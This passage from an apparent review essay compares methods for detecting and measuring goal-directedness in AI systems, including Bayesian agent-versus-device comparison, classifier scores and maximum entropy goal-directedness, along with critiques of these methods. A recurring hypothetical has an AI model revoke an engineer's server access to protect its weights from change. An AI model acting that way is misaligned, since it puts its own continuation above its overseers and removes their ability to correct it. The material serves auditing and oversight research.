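which sums over candidate goals u instead. To find π_u, the observer needs a model of the environment, from which she calculates the best action for goal u at every step. She assumes that the agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, in which case all the other actions are equally likely. She doesn't know ε, so she averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there are A possible actions, one of them is best at each step, and the agent took the best one T⁺ times out of T, the average comes to

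π_u = (1/(A − 1))^(T − T⁺) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺),

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior weight, so Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The observer never has to choose a goal, because any goal that predicts the behaviour well raises M_g, even if another goal predicts it equally well.

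### Ten steps down a corridor

Suppose a system that can move in four directions takes ten steps straight down a corridor. The far end has two possible targets, one on the left and one on the right, and the observer considers them equally likely. A device receives the same input at every step, so four probabilities describe it, one for each direction.

Going straight is the best action for both targets, so T⁺ = T = 10, and each goal gives the ten steps a probability of 1/11. Their average, M_g, is also 1/11, or 0.091. For the devices, Orseau and colleagues average over every possible set of probabilities for the four directions, which gives

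M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 0.0035.

The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.0035), or about 0.96. The two goals predicted exactly the same steps, so they remain at 50:50, and an observer can be 96% sure that the system has a goal without having learned anything about which of the two it is. On the server, weight protection and tighter security both predict that the engineer will lose her access, so the logs could be evidence of an agent without being evidence for either goal over the other.

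To get the 96%, we multiply each mixture's predictions across the steps. The agent mixture gives "straight" a probability of 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. The device mixture starts at 1/4, then gives 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. Under the agent description, the targets' positions singled out "straight" before the system moved, whereas under the device description only the first few steps did.

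The observer can remove this advantage by adding a device that always goes straight. If she gives it a quarter of the weight in the device mixture, M_d becomes 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.0035, or about 0.25, and the probability that the system is an agent falls from 0.96 to about 0.26, even though its behavior has not changed. Observing more straight steps would not settle the question. After a hundred of them, an observer who left out this device would be more than 99.9% sure that the system is an agent, while one who included it would be only about 4% sure.

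The probability of an agent fell to 0.26 partly because the new device never makes a mistake, while the agents have unknown error rates. If the observer also gives a quarter of each goal's weight to an agent that never errs, the probability of an agent rises to about 0.56. A near tie seems right, because "go straight" and "get to the end" predict the same ten steps. She would learn more by putting a bend in the corridor, where the two descriptions predict different steps.

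The result also depends on the candidate goals. If both targets on her list were behind the system, every step would count as a mistake, and the probability of an agent would be about 0.0004 against the original devices. If she added eighteen equally likely goals that predicted steps in other directions, the two good ones would have only a tenth of the weight, and the probability would fall from 0.96 to about 0.72. A constant utility function does less harm here than in the tests Amin and Singh studied, because all four directions tie for best and ten straight steps therefore have a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million.

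### Circling, wall-following and chasing balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a candidate goal. The devices chose a direction based on the last move and the kind of square ahead, which together give 24 contexts. The results below are negative log likelihoods, −ln P, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

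| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight and turned at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another (goals may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same path (goals may not change) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
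| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The triangle's direct route to the balloon favours an agent description over a mechanical one by about 940 to 1. Its roundabout route wasted thirty steps but favours the agent description more strongly, by about 100,000 to 1, because simple reactions to the square ahead explain that path even worse. The method therefore measures how confident an observer should be that there is an agent, not how well or how strongly the agent pursues its goal. Measuring those requires a different quantity, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness.

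The agent description of the wall-follower loses partly because none of the four candidate goals is about walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but they think the temptation fades once a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, explains the whole path. That is plausible for this path, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm it, because the goal of avoiding walls was not tested.

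On one path, allowing the agent's goal to change reverses the result. The triangle sets off towards one balloon and later goes to another, so a large part of the path looks like a mistake under any fixed goal. With fixed goals, the device description is favoured by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so that changes become rarer over time, and the agent description is favoured by an even larger factor. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one, but the mixture did not yet show which one.

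An agent description has to limit how often goals can change. Baker and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the goal can change after every move. Their model then infers the dot's goal only from what it last moved towards. An auditor who allowed this for the server could explain any sequence of commands as a sequence of short-lived goals, which is why Orseau and colleagues penalize each change.

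The comparison gives random movement a 0.92 probability of being a device, but neither description fits it well. A rule that gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. The comparison shows only which of the two explanations is better, so an auditor should also check whether the better one predicts the behaviour better than chance.

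The comparison also gives the agents more information than the devices. The agents plan with a full map of the grid, while the devices have only a view of one square and a record of one move. A fairer test would include devices with access to their position, such as a list of moves for each position. Such a list would do badly on a single trip, since its move at every new square would be a guess, but the experiments tried none of the many devices between a full list of positions and a view of one square.

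### Mistakes that aren't random

The agents in these experiments fail only by occasionally choosing another action at random, even though they know the best one at every step. Real planners also fail because planning is hard. A weak chess player's mistakes follow a pattern, and a model that treats them as random will need a high error rate to explain them, which makes the play look less directed at checkmate.

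Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, replace the random errors with a limited planner. Their agent searches ahead until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. In one example, an agent whose goal is a blue gem uses its only key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it needs two other keys first, and gets stuck. Their method still infers this goal, because a short-sighted planner pursuing it would make that mistake. They assume that there is an agent, but a model like theirs could replace the random errors in the agent mixture.

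Some variation isn't a mistake. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes agents that try to keep their future paths as varied as possible. They can perform as well as reward-maximising agents while behaving much more diversely, and the paper suggests they could even count as having more agency. With only balloons on the list, the agent mixture would count these agents' detours as errors.

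Each such addition lets the agent mixture explain more kinds of behaviour. If the auditor doesn't give the devices similar freedom, she biases the comparison towards finding an agent.

### Including every possible device

The corridor verdict depended on a device that somebody had to think of. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues consider including every device, using a method due to Ray Solomonoff. The device mixture then contains every program that predicts outputs from the history, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If any program in the mixture describes the system correctly, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as that program. Its total prediction loss is at most ℓ bits greater than the program's, however long the record.

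However, some of these programs are planners with a goal written into them. Let c be the length in bits of a program that reads in a goal and computes the best actions for it. Combining this planner with a goal that takes ℓ(u) bits to describe gives a device of about ℓ(u) + c bits that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. Every agent is therefore matched by a device with at least 2^(−c) times the agent's weight, so M_d is at least 2^(−c) × M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, no matter how long the auditor watches.

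This limit matters only if c is small. If c is ten bits, the odds stop at about 1,000 to 1, but if it is several thousand bits, nobody will ever reach the limit. A similar limit applies in the other direction if the agent mixture includes the trivial goal of doing whatever a given device would do. The auditor can still compare the two descriptions within these limits.

The speed prior weakens the first limit by penalizing a program for its running time as well as its length. A device that contains a planner is then penalized for the planner's search, which for a game like Go would be enormous. To beat the agent description, the device would have to find the moves some quicker way. But the agent description still gets no penalty for planning, because the observer's calculation of the best actions isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues saw that this could make everything look like an agent, since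 any device could avoid the penalty by being described as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device.

Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by giving a goal a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). This divides the weight of a goal that takes 20 bits to state by a further factor of about a million, and the weight of a goal that spells out a 1,000-bit policy by a further 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The change penalises disguised devices most heavily, but it also penalises real goals that are complicated. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling as an example and don't derive it. Their gridworld experiments use the small mixtures, so neither universal prior has been tested in practice.

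On the server, the obvious device is a language model that has only learned to continue text. It would have been trained on many administrators' logs, and it might have had to learn what the administrators were trying to do in order to predict their next command. If so, it would already contain something like the planner, and it could be almost impossible to tell the two descriptions apart by their predictions.

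### Scoring a policy against random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw goals at random instead of listing them. They ask whether a policy is near-optimal for many reward functions, particularly sparse ones, which reward only a few states or transitions.

They compare three ways of generating a policy. Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for every state. Uniform reward sampling assigns a random reward to every state or transition and then picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but leaves most or some of the rewards at about zero. Sparse reward functions are simpler to specify, and a policy that does well on them usually has to look several steps ahead. The score of a policy π is a ratio, for example

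G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

For example, the small server from earlier has two states, ON and OFF, and four possible policies, so random actions produce each policy with probability 1/4. If each state gets a random reward, OFF is the better state half of the time. When it is, the best policy is the one that removes the engineer's access and leaves it off, so that policy scores (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The opposite policy, which restores her access and leaves it on, also scores 2. Always switching and always leaving the state unchanged both score 0.

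If random rewards are assigned to transitions instead and the discount factor is close to 1, the two policies that settle in one state score about 1.4, and the policy that always switches scores about 1.2. The program that rotates access between two shifts of engineers therefore goes from 0 to slightly above chance, though its goal is equally definite in both cases. G measures how common it is for a goal to produce a given policy, so a system that single-mindedly pursues an unusual goal can get a low score.

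Larger environments have too many reward functions to enumerate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies derived from random rewards and policies chosen at random. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then G = p/(1 − p). Orseau and colleagues calculate the same odds, but with a device mixture in place of the randomly chosen policies. Xu and Rivera call their version a rough approximation and consider the original definition more elegant.

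Policies that act at random are a weak set of devices for comparison. A wall-follower behaves nothing like them, so a classifier may label it goal-directed just because it is not random.

### Toy environments and a taxi

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which every state had an action that stayed put. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and a random one for the other half. How often a policy stayed put was the best predictor of which kind it was, followed by how many other states were within reach of the states it visited. Policies that stayed put less and had more states within reach were more likely to be optimal for some reward function. Xu and Rivera connect this result with earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

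This result depends on the structure of the environment. In environments with random transition probabilities, the most common optimal policy turned up only one to three times across 10,000 sampled reward functions. Optimal policies in these environments were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so a classifier had little to distinguish them by. Even in the structured environments, the classifiers could not adequately separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

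Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard simulated game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. A neural network learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones, but what it had learned to detect was less clear. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in policies trained to deliver the passenger, so that the cab got stuck in loops, the classifier's scores stayed about the same. The scores also didn't change when they swapped actions in pairs in a way that preserved only whether the cab stayed put. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than coherence, such as how often a policy stays in one place. That measure wouldn't distinguish an agent that keeps moving from the circling triangle, which also never stays in one place but is clearly a device by Orseau and colleagues' method.

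### Sparse training in a language model

Xu and Rivera also tried to apply the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's open-weight language model. They fine-tuned copies of it on school mathematics problems. Some copies were trained with a dense loss, which scored their prediction of every token (a word or piece of a word), and others with a sparse loss, which scored only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations.

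The classifier was more than 70% accurate. It also worked on copies fine-tuned on a second set of mathematics problems, rating the one-token copies most sparse, the ten-token copies next and the dense copies least. In a further test, it classified a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera describe that result as preliminary and tentative.

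These experiments detect how a model was trained, which is only weak evidence that it has goals. In a game, a sparse reward encourages planning because the player's early moves determine whether it reaches the reward. During this fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a text that already exists, so its predictions can't change what comes next or which tokens count towards the loss. A sparse loss corrects the model less often but doesn't give it an outcome to work towards. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be responding to quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they have not shown it works on other types of model. They also warn against assuming that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies, since that is the hypothesis they set out to test.

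## Measuring goal-directedness when the goal is unknown

Orseau and colleagues' method gives the probability that a system is an agent, but doesn't measure how well the system pursues its goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that falls when a system pursues its goal less consistently. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and base it on Dennett's predictive approach to goals.

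### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

A mouse starts in the middle of a maze. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

This mouse makes mistakes, so we need to know what the goal predicts about an imperfect mouse. Its average utility could be anything from −1 to 1. For each possible average, MEG uses the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. For example, a mouse could average 0.6 by going to the cheese every time the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. But the goal doesn't explain why the mouse would favour one side, and the most random policy with the same average goes to the cheese 80% of the time on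 both sides.

For a single choice, all these policies have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where d is the choice, s is what the mouse sees, and the sum runs over all the choices d′ it could make. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, at high values it nearly always makes the best choice, and at very negative values it nearly always makes the worst. Going to the cheese 80% of the time corresponds to β = ln 2.

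The next step is to find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The 80% policy wins, with 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting a coin toss gives ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. With several decisions, we add up the differences:

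MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (ln π̂(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/number of options))],

where the sum runs over the decisions D and the maximum over the most random policies π̂ for the goal U.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, that record is about 47 times as probable under the 80% policy as under coin tossing. Longer tasks can yield more evidence. Ten choices between four directions, for example, allow a score of up to 13.9, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

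A system gets the highest score if its policy is the only optimal one for the goal. If several actions are equally good, the predictions spread across them and the score is lower, since it is easier to do well by accident. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same policy. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make the mouse that always goes to the cheese look more goal-directed, even though its goal would be the same.

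A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. They mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

MEG compares the goal only with chance, not with devices, so Dennett's lectern can pass as goal-directed. An auditor who models the lectern as choosing between staying, moving left and moving right will see it always stay, which gives it the highest possible score for the goal of staying put. She can avoid this by giving it only one option, but then she has decided beforehand that the lectern has no choices to make. Similarly, a high score for the model on the server doesn't rule out that a simple rule predicts its commands just as well.

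### Taking the maximum over possible goals

An auditor often has no particular goal in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. For such cases, they calculate MEG for every utility function in a class and take the highest value:

MEG_class(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π).

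This version does find a goal, namely the utility function that fits the behaviour best and so gives the maximum score. But the auditor doesn't have to believe that this is the system's real goal, and several utility functions may tie. If all that matters in the mouse example is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three to consider: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. Wanting the cheese with a positive β and wanting to avoid it with a negative β predict the same behaviour, so both score 0.19. The auditor can conclude from the score that the mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese in some way, but she has to assume that the mouse is competent before she can say whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

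She can choose target variables and allow every utility function that depends on them, instead of listing goals. This partly addresses the worry about goals nobody has thought of. She doesn't need to guess which preferences the recommender might be steering its users towards, as long as she measures their preferences.

Adding goals to the class can never lower the score, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' mixture each additional goal takes weight from the others. A large class can therefore fit noise. Even with only one goal in the class, a mouse that chooses by coin toss may go to the cheese in seven of ten trials, which gives a score of 0.08. An auditor with a short record should check what score random behaviour would typically get over the same number of trials.

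For tasks with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the end. It gives each action a in state s at time t the value

Q_t(a, s) = E[U_t + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_{t+1}(a′, s′))],

in which the logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum over the next actions a′. It allows for the mistakes that a system with this β will make later. The predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). The algorithm then compares the average utility that the real system gets with the average that the predicted policy gets, raises β if the real system does better, and lowers it if the real system does worse. When the goal is known, this leads to the best β.

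When the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function as well. Roughly, it raises the utility of states that the real system visits more often than predicted and lowers the utility of states it visits less often. If the utility function is a neural network, the search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound. A high score is still evidence of goal-directedness, but a low one may mean that the search failed.

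### An agent beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of also pushing the agent up one square. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

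One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each size. It then scored each policy against the reward that policy was optimal for and, separately, against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
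| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal falls by about half because more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach, which makes success weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score with the goal unknown hardly changes. When the region has four squares, the optimal policy still heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the same route, and it scores higher because fewer policies do well on it. An auditor using this method would correctly conclude that the agent has a goal but would misidentify it.

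In the first row, the score is lower when the goal is unknown than when it is known. That couldn't happen if the search always found the best-fitting goal and the network could represent the true one, so the search probably missed the best-fitting goal. The shortfall is small on this forty-square grid, but it may be larger in more complex environments.

The bias toward narrow goals can also be calculated for the server. Suppose the model can issue 100 commands, ten of which each remove one administrator. Its goal is to have one fewer administrator, no matter which, and it always removes the engineer because her name is first on the list. The true goal gives each of the ten commands a probability of 1/10, so it scores ln(1/10) − ln(1/100), or 2.3. The goal of locking out this engineer gives the command that removes her a probability of 1, so it scores 4.6. The auditor would conclude that the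 model is targeting her, although it would have removed anyone whose name came first.

In another experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time. With 10% random actions, its MEG score was 2.4 when measured against the environment's reward and 26.1 when the goal was treated as unknown. The scores were 0.20 and 2.9 at 50%, and both were close to zero at 90%. The large gap at 10% may arise because MEG uses the most random policy that achieves a given expected reward to predict behaviour. Such a policy rarely makes costly mistakes, but this agent was as likely to make them beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the environment's reward predicted its behaviour poorly. An auditor who guessed the right goal could therefore have seen a low score and failed to detect that the agent was goal-directed, while the search over utility functions did detect this by fitting a different goal.

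### Finding distant goals in nearby outcomes

A model that wants nobody to have altered its weights a month from now may do nothing visible about it today except change a few permissions. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that lets an auditor look for evidence of such a goal without waiting a month. Let T be the distant outcome and S a set of variables that screens T off from the system's decisions, which means that once we know S, the decisions tell us nothing more about T. Then, with every utility function over each set of variables allowed,

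MEG_T ≤ MEG_S.

Suppose the model's commands today can affect next month's weights only through the permissions in force tonight. For each possible set of permissions s, we can average the distant utility over what is likely to follow from it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) U_T(t).

Every policy then has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so both calculations use the same most random policies. For any goal about next month, there is a goal about tonight's permissions that yields the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues call the goal about permissions a pseudo-terminal goal, since the system's behaviour doesn't show whether it values the permissions for their own sake.

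The auditor can therefore measure the model's goal-directedness towards tonight's permissions, and a high score will be evidence of some goal, near or distant. The theorem is even more useful when the score is low, because if the true maximum for tonight's permissions is close to zero, so is the score for every later outcome that depends on the model's decisions only through those permissions, including outcomes she never thought of. But the search over utility functions gives only a lower bound, so in a large system she can't be sure that a low result is the true maximum.

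She also has to choose variables that screen off the future. If the model can copy its weights to another machine, recording tonight's permissions is not enough. Suppose instead that half of the engineers who ask for access are hostile to the model and half are friendly, and the model protects its weights by admitting only the friendly ones. It grants access half the time, so its score for access alone is zero. If she records each engineer's attitude together with the access, the score rises to 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Similarly, an obedient language model may look aimless if she records only the outcomes, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the target variables when a system pursues whatever goal it is told to pursue.

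An auditor can't tell from a high score for tonight's permissions whether the model has goals that extend past tonight, so the score isn't enough to predict that the model will resist shutdown.

### What the score depends on

The choice of variables can determine the result. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. A model that always prints its most probable next word would get the highest score whatever the text was about. For the model on the server, the auditor should instead score accounts and permissions, and exclude the command log because it records the model's actions.

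Too few variables cause the opposite error, because a system that works hard for something nobody measures may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean the system isn't goal-directed. The score can also change when the same variable has two possible values instead of twenty.

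The auditor must be able to run other policies in the system's environment to find out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Last week's log doesn't show this, so she would need a copy of the server where she could issue her own commands. Even then, the calculation may be too large. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and call them preliminary.

MEG also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first action may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment, and their scores can then differ by any amount. A goal that predicts behaviour well in the sampled situations may match the system's real goal only in those situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the conditions could distinguish the two goals, but leave this to future work.

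### Rajcic and Søgaard on goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they use MEG as their main example. They raise some technical objections that they expect could easily be addressed. They also conclude that MEG's definition is too permissive, because it makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They base this on the example of a maze without cheese, where wandering does as well as searching.

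MEG gives the opposite result. If no action affects the utility, every policy attains the same utility, and the most random of them chooses actions uniformly at random. The goal therefore predicts behaviour no better than chance, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any system can get in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That would matter if MEG measured a system's share of the maximum score, but it measures evidence of goal-directedness, and behaviour in this maze provides none.

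They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the verdict depends on how one formalises the case, since the mouse makes choices that lead to different states with the same utility. But the calculation gives zero here too, even if the choices count as affecting the state, because every choice has the same expected utility. The score could be higher only if the utility function distinguished between entering from the left and from the right, which would make it a different goal.

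The objection is right that MEG can't detect a preference that doesn't affect behavior. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that dislikes it may behave identically in a maze without any, and both score zero. To tell them apart, the auditor has to put cheese in the maze. The auditor also needs a separate test of ability to identify a mouse that wants the cheese but is bad at finding it.

### Cheese, cheddar or this piece of cheese

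A more fundamental objection concerns granularity, or how precisely a goal must be specified. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese would settle for cream cheese, or whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy its goal. Such questions are endless, and in their view definitions precise enough to answer them would be impractical and might not work outside toy examples.

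This harms identification more than detection. If "this cheese" and "any cheese" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, they get the same score, and listing both doesn't lower the maximum. In CliffWorld, for example, the search couldn't recover the extent of the goal region but still detected an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard say existing approaches assume that goals can be enumerated. The version of MEG with target variables doesn't enumerate goals, but someone still has to enumerate the variables.

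Detection suffers when those variables are too coarse. Suppose the maze contains cheddar in half of the trials and brie in the other half, and the mouse always approaches cheddar and always avoids brie. If the auditor records only whether the mouse got cheese, it gets cheese half the time and scores zero. If she records which cheese it got, it scores 0.69. She doesn't need to know in advance that the mouse likes cheddar, but she does need to record the kind of cheese. Recording everything wouldn't solve the problem, because a full record of the mouse's steps would give the maximum score to any mouse that always follows the same rule. Detection therefore depends much more on how finely we describe the outcomes than on how finely we describe the goal.

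### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the maze. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each decision now depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and standard probability calculations don't work with loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The mice may also reason about each other. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

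The loop disappears if we draw the diagram one time step at a time, since each mouse can react only to what the other has already done. An auditor can also score A without solving the game, by observing how B behaves and treating B as part of A's environment. If B tends to follow A, the calculation will give a high value to leading B away from the cheese and coming back, so the bluff will raise A's score. If she suspects that the mice share a goal, she can also use MEG to score the pair together, treating both mice's moves as the decisions.

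This works less well if B adapts to the kind of mouse it faces. To calculate MEG, the auditor must know what would happen if A followed other policies, and B may behave differently towards a mouse that it expects to move at random. Her score for A then holds only for the partner and conditions she modelled. That is a serious restriction for language models that work alongside people and other models, but it doesn't mean there is nothing to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", though they think it may be evidence of an inadequate framework.

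### Probes that could not tell two tasks apart

MEG treats a system as a black box, so researchers could try to avoid MEG's problems by looking inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work, and criticise Xu and Rivera's classifiers in particular. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may realise the same goal in very different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system, as with the mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow.

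Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then used probes to try to identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They acknowledge that the failure may be due to the probes, but believe the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

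The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the probes failed to extract the learned task from a list of weights. The weights must contain that information, since they determine how the network sorts every point, and anyone could recover it by running the network on a few labelled points. It is hard to find in a list of weights because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list without changing what the network does. Xu and Rivera used activations instead. The experiment also concerns identification, since the probes had to classify networks by which of two tasks they had learned, and a network that sorts points isn't pursuing an outcome, whichever task it learned.

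Probes of activations have had more success within a single model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it navigated a grid. They decoded a coarse map of where the model and its goal were. Their result is compatible with multiple realisability, which makes it risky to use a probe on a model other than the one it was trained on. The result also doesn't establish that the model was pursuing the goal, since the prompt described the grid and the model might represent the goal's location for other reasons.

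Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that cells in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task without representing a particular goal. They take this as a warning that researchers may look for representations of specific goals and find none. But if an auditor found something similar in a network, it would be evidence that the network was working towards some outcome, even if nobody could tell which one.

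### Relative to a model, but not arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion has a parallel in reinforcement learning. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging whether a system has agency requires first choosing where the system ends and its environment begins, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. These choices make up a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so in one frame and no goal in another.

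*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a car's speed is also relative to a frame, and people who agree on the frame can still be wrong about the speed. MEG is relative in the same way. Once two auditors agree on the decisions, the target variables, the class of utility functions and the situations, the score is fixed regardless of which answer they prefer.

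Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting scores of goal-directedness. Abel and colleagues say that they have not yet defined frames mathematically and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. They suggest predictive power as a candidate, following Dennett. An auditor's purpose also narrows the choice. If she has been asked about the engineer's access, she has a reason to score permissions but not the length of the model's file names. She should still report that the model's behaviour is directed at permissions in the situations she tested, and not simply that the model is goal-directed.

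Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use of the measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply the methods only where these hold. In the simulations they prefer, observers would watch for features such as persistence without defining any goals. But to say that a system persists, an observer has to say what it persists in. A model that locks the engineer out by five different methods, for example, looks persistent only to someone who has noticed that all five have the same result. The observer of a simulation therefore also has to choose which outcomes to record. A simulation would, though, give the observer the environment needed to calculate MEG.

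## Testing whether choices fit any goal at all

The search for a best-fitting utility function can fail, so an auditor can't treat a low MEG score as proof that no goal fits. Economists avoid this problem with a test that shows whether any utility function could explain a list of choices, without having to find one. They developed the test for shoppers, but it applies to anything that divides a limited budget between goods whose prices change.

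Suppose the model on the server has four hours of machine time each night to split between backups and security scans. On Monday a backup takes one hour and a scan takes two. On Tuesday a backup takes two hours and a scan takes one. These times act as prices, so Monday's prices are (1, 2) and Tuesday's are (2, 1). We write (x, y) for x backups and y scans.

Suppose first that the model runs (0, 2) on Monday and (2, 0) on Tuesday. On Monday, it uses all four hours to run two scans, when two backups would take only two hours. On Tuesday, it uses all four hours to run two backups, when two scans would take only two. If more jobs are always better, no utility function explains both choices. By swapping the two nights' jobs, the model could have done the same four jobs in four hours instead of eight.

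Now suppose that the model runs (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) on Tuesday. Either choice would have taken eight hours on the other night, so the model never rejected one in favor of the other. The utility functions x + y and x² + y² both fit these choices, but they rank three backups and two scans, (3, 2), differently against (4, 0). The first gives (3, 2) a utility of 5 and (4, 0) a utility of 4, while the second gives them 13 and 16. The bundle (3, 2) takes at least seven hours on either night, so the model never could have chosen it. The auditor therefore knows that some utility function fits the model's choices, but can't tell which one is correct.

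### Afriat's theorem

In economics, a system reveals a preference for one bundle over another if it chose the first when the second cost no more than the first. The preference is strict if the second cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle a to bundle b, the system must not have chosen b when a cost less.

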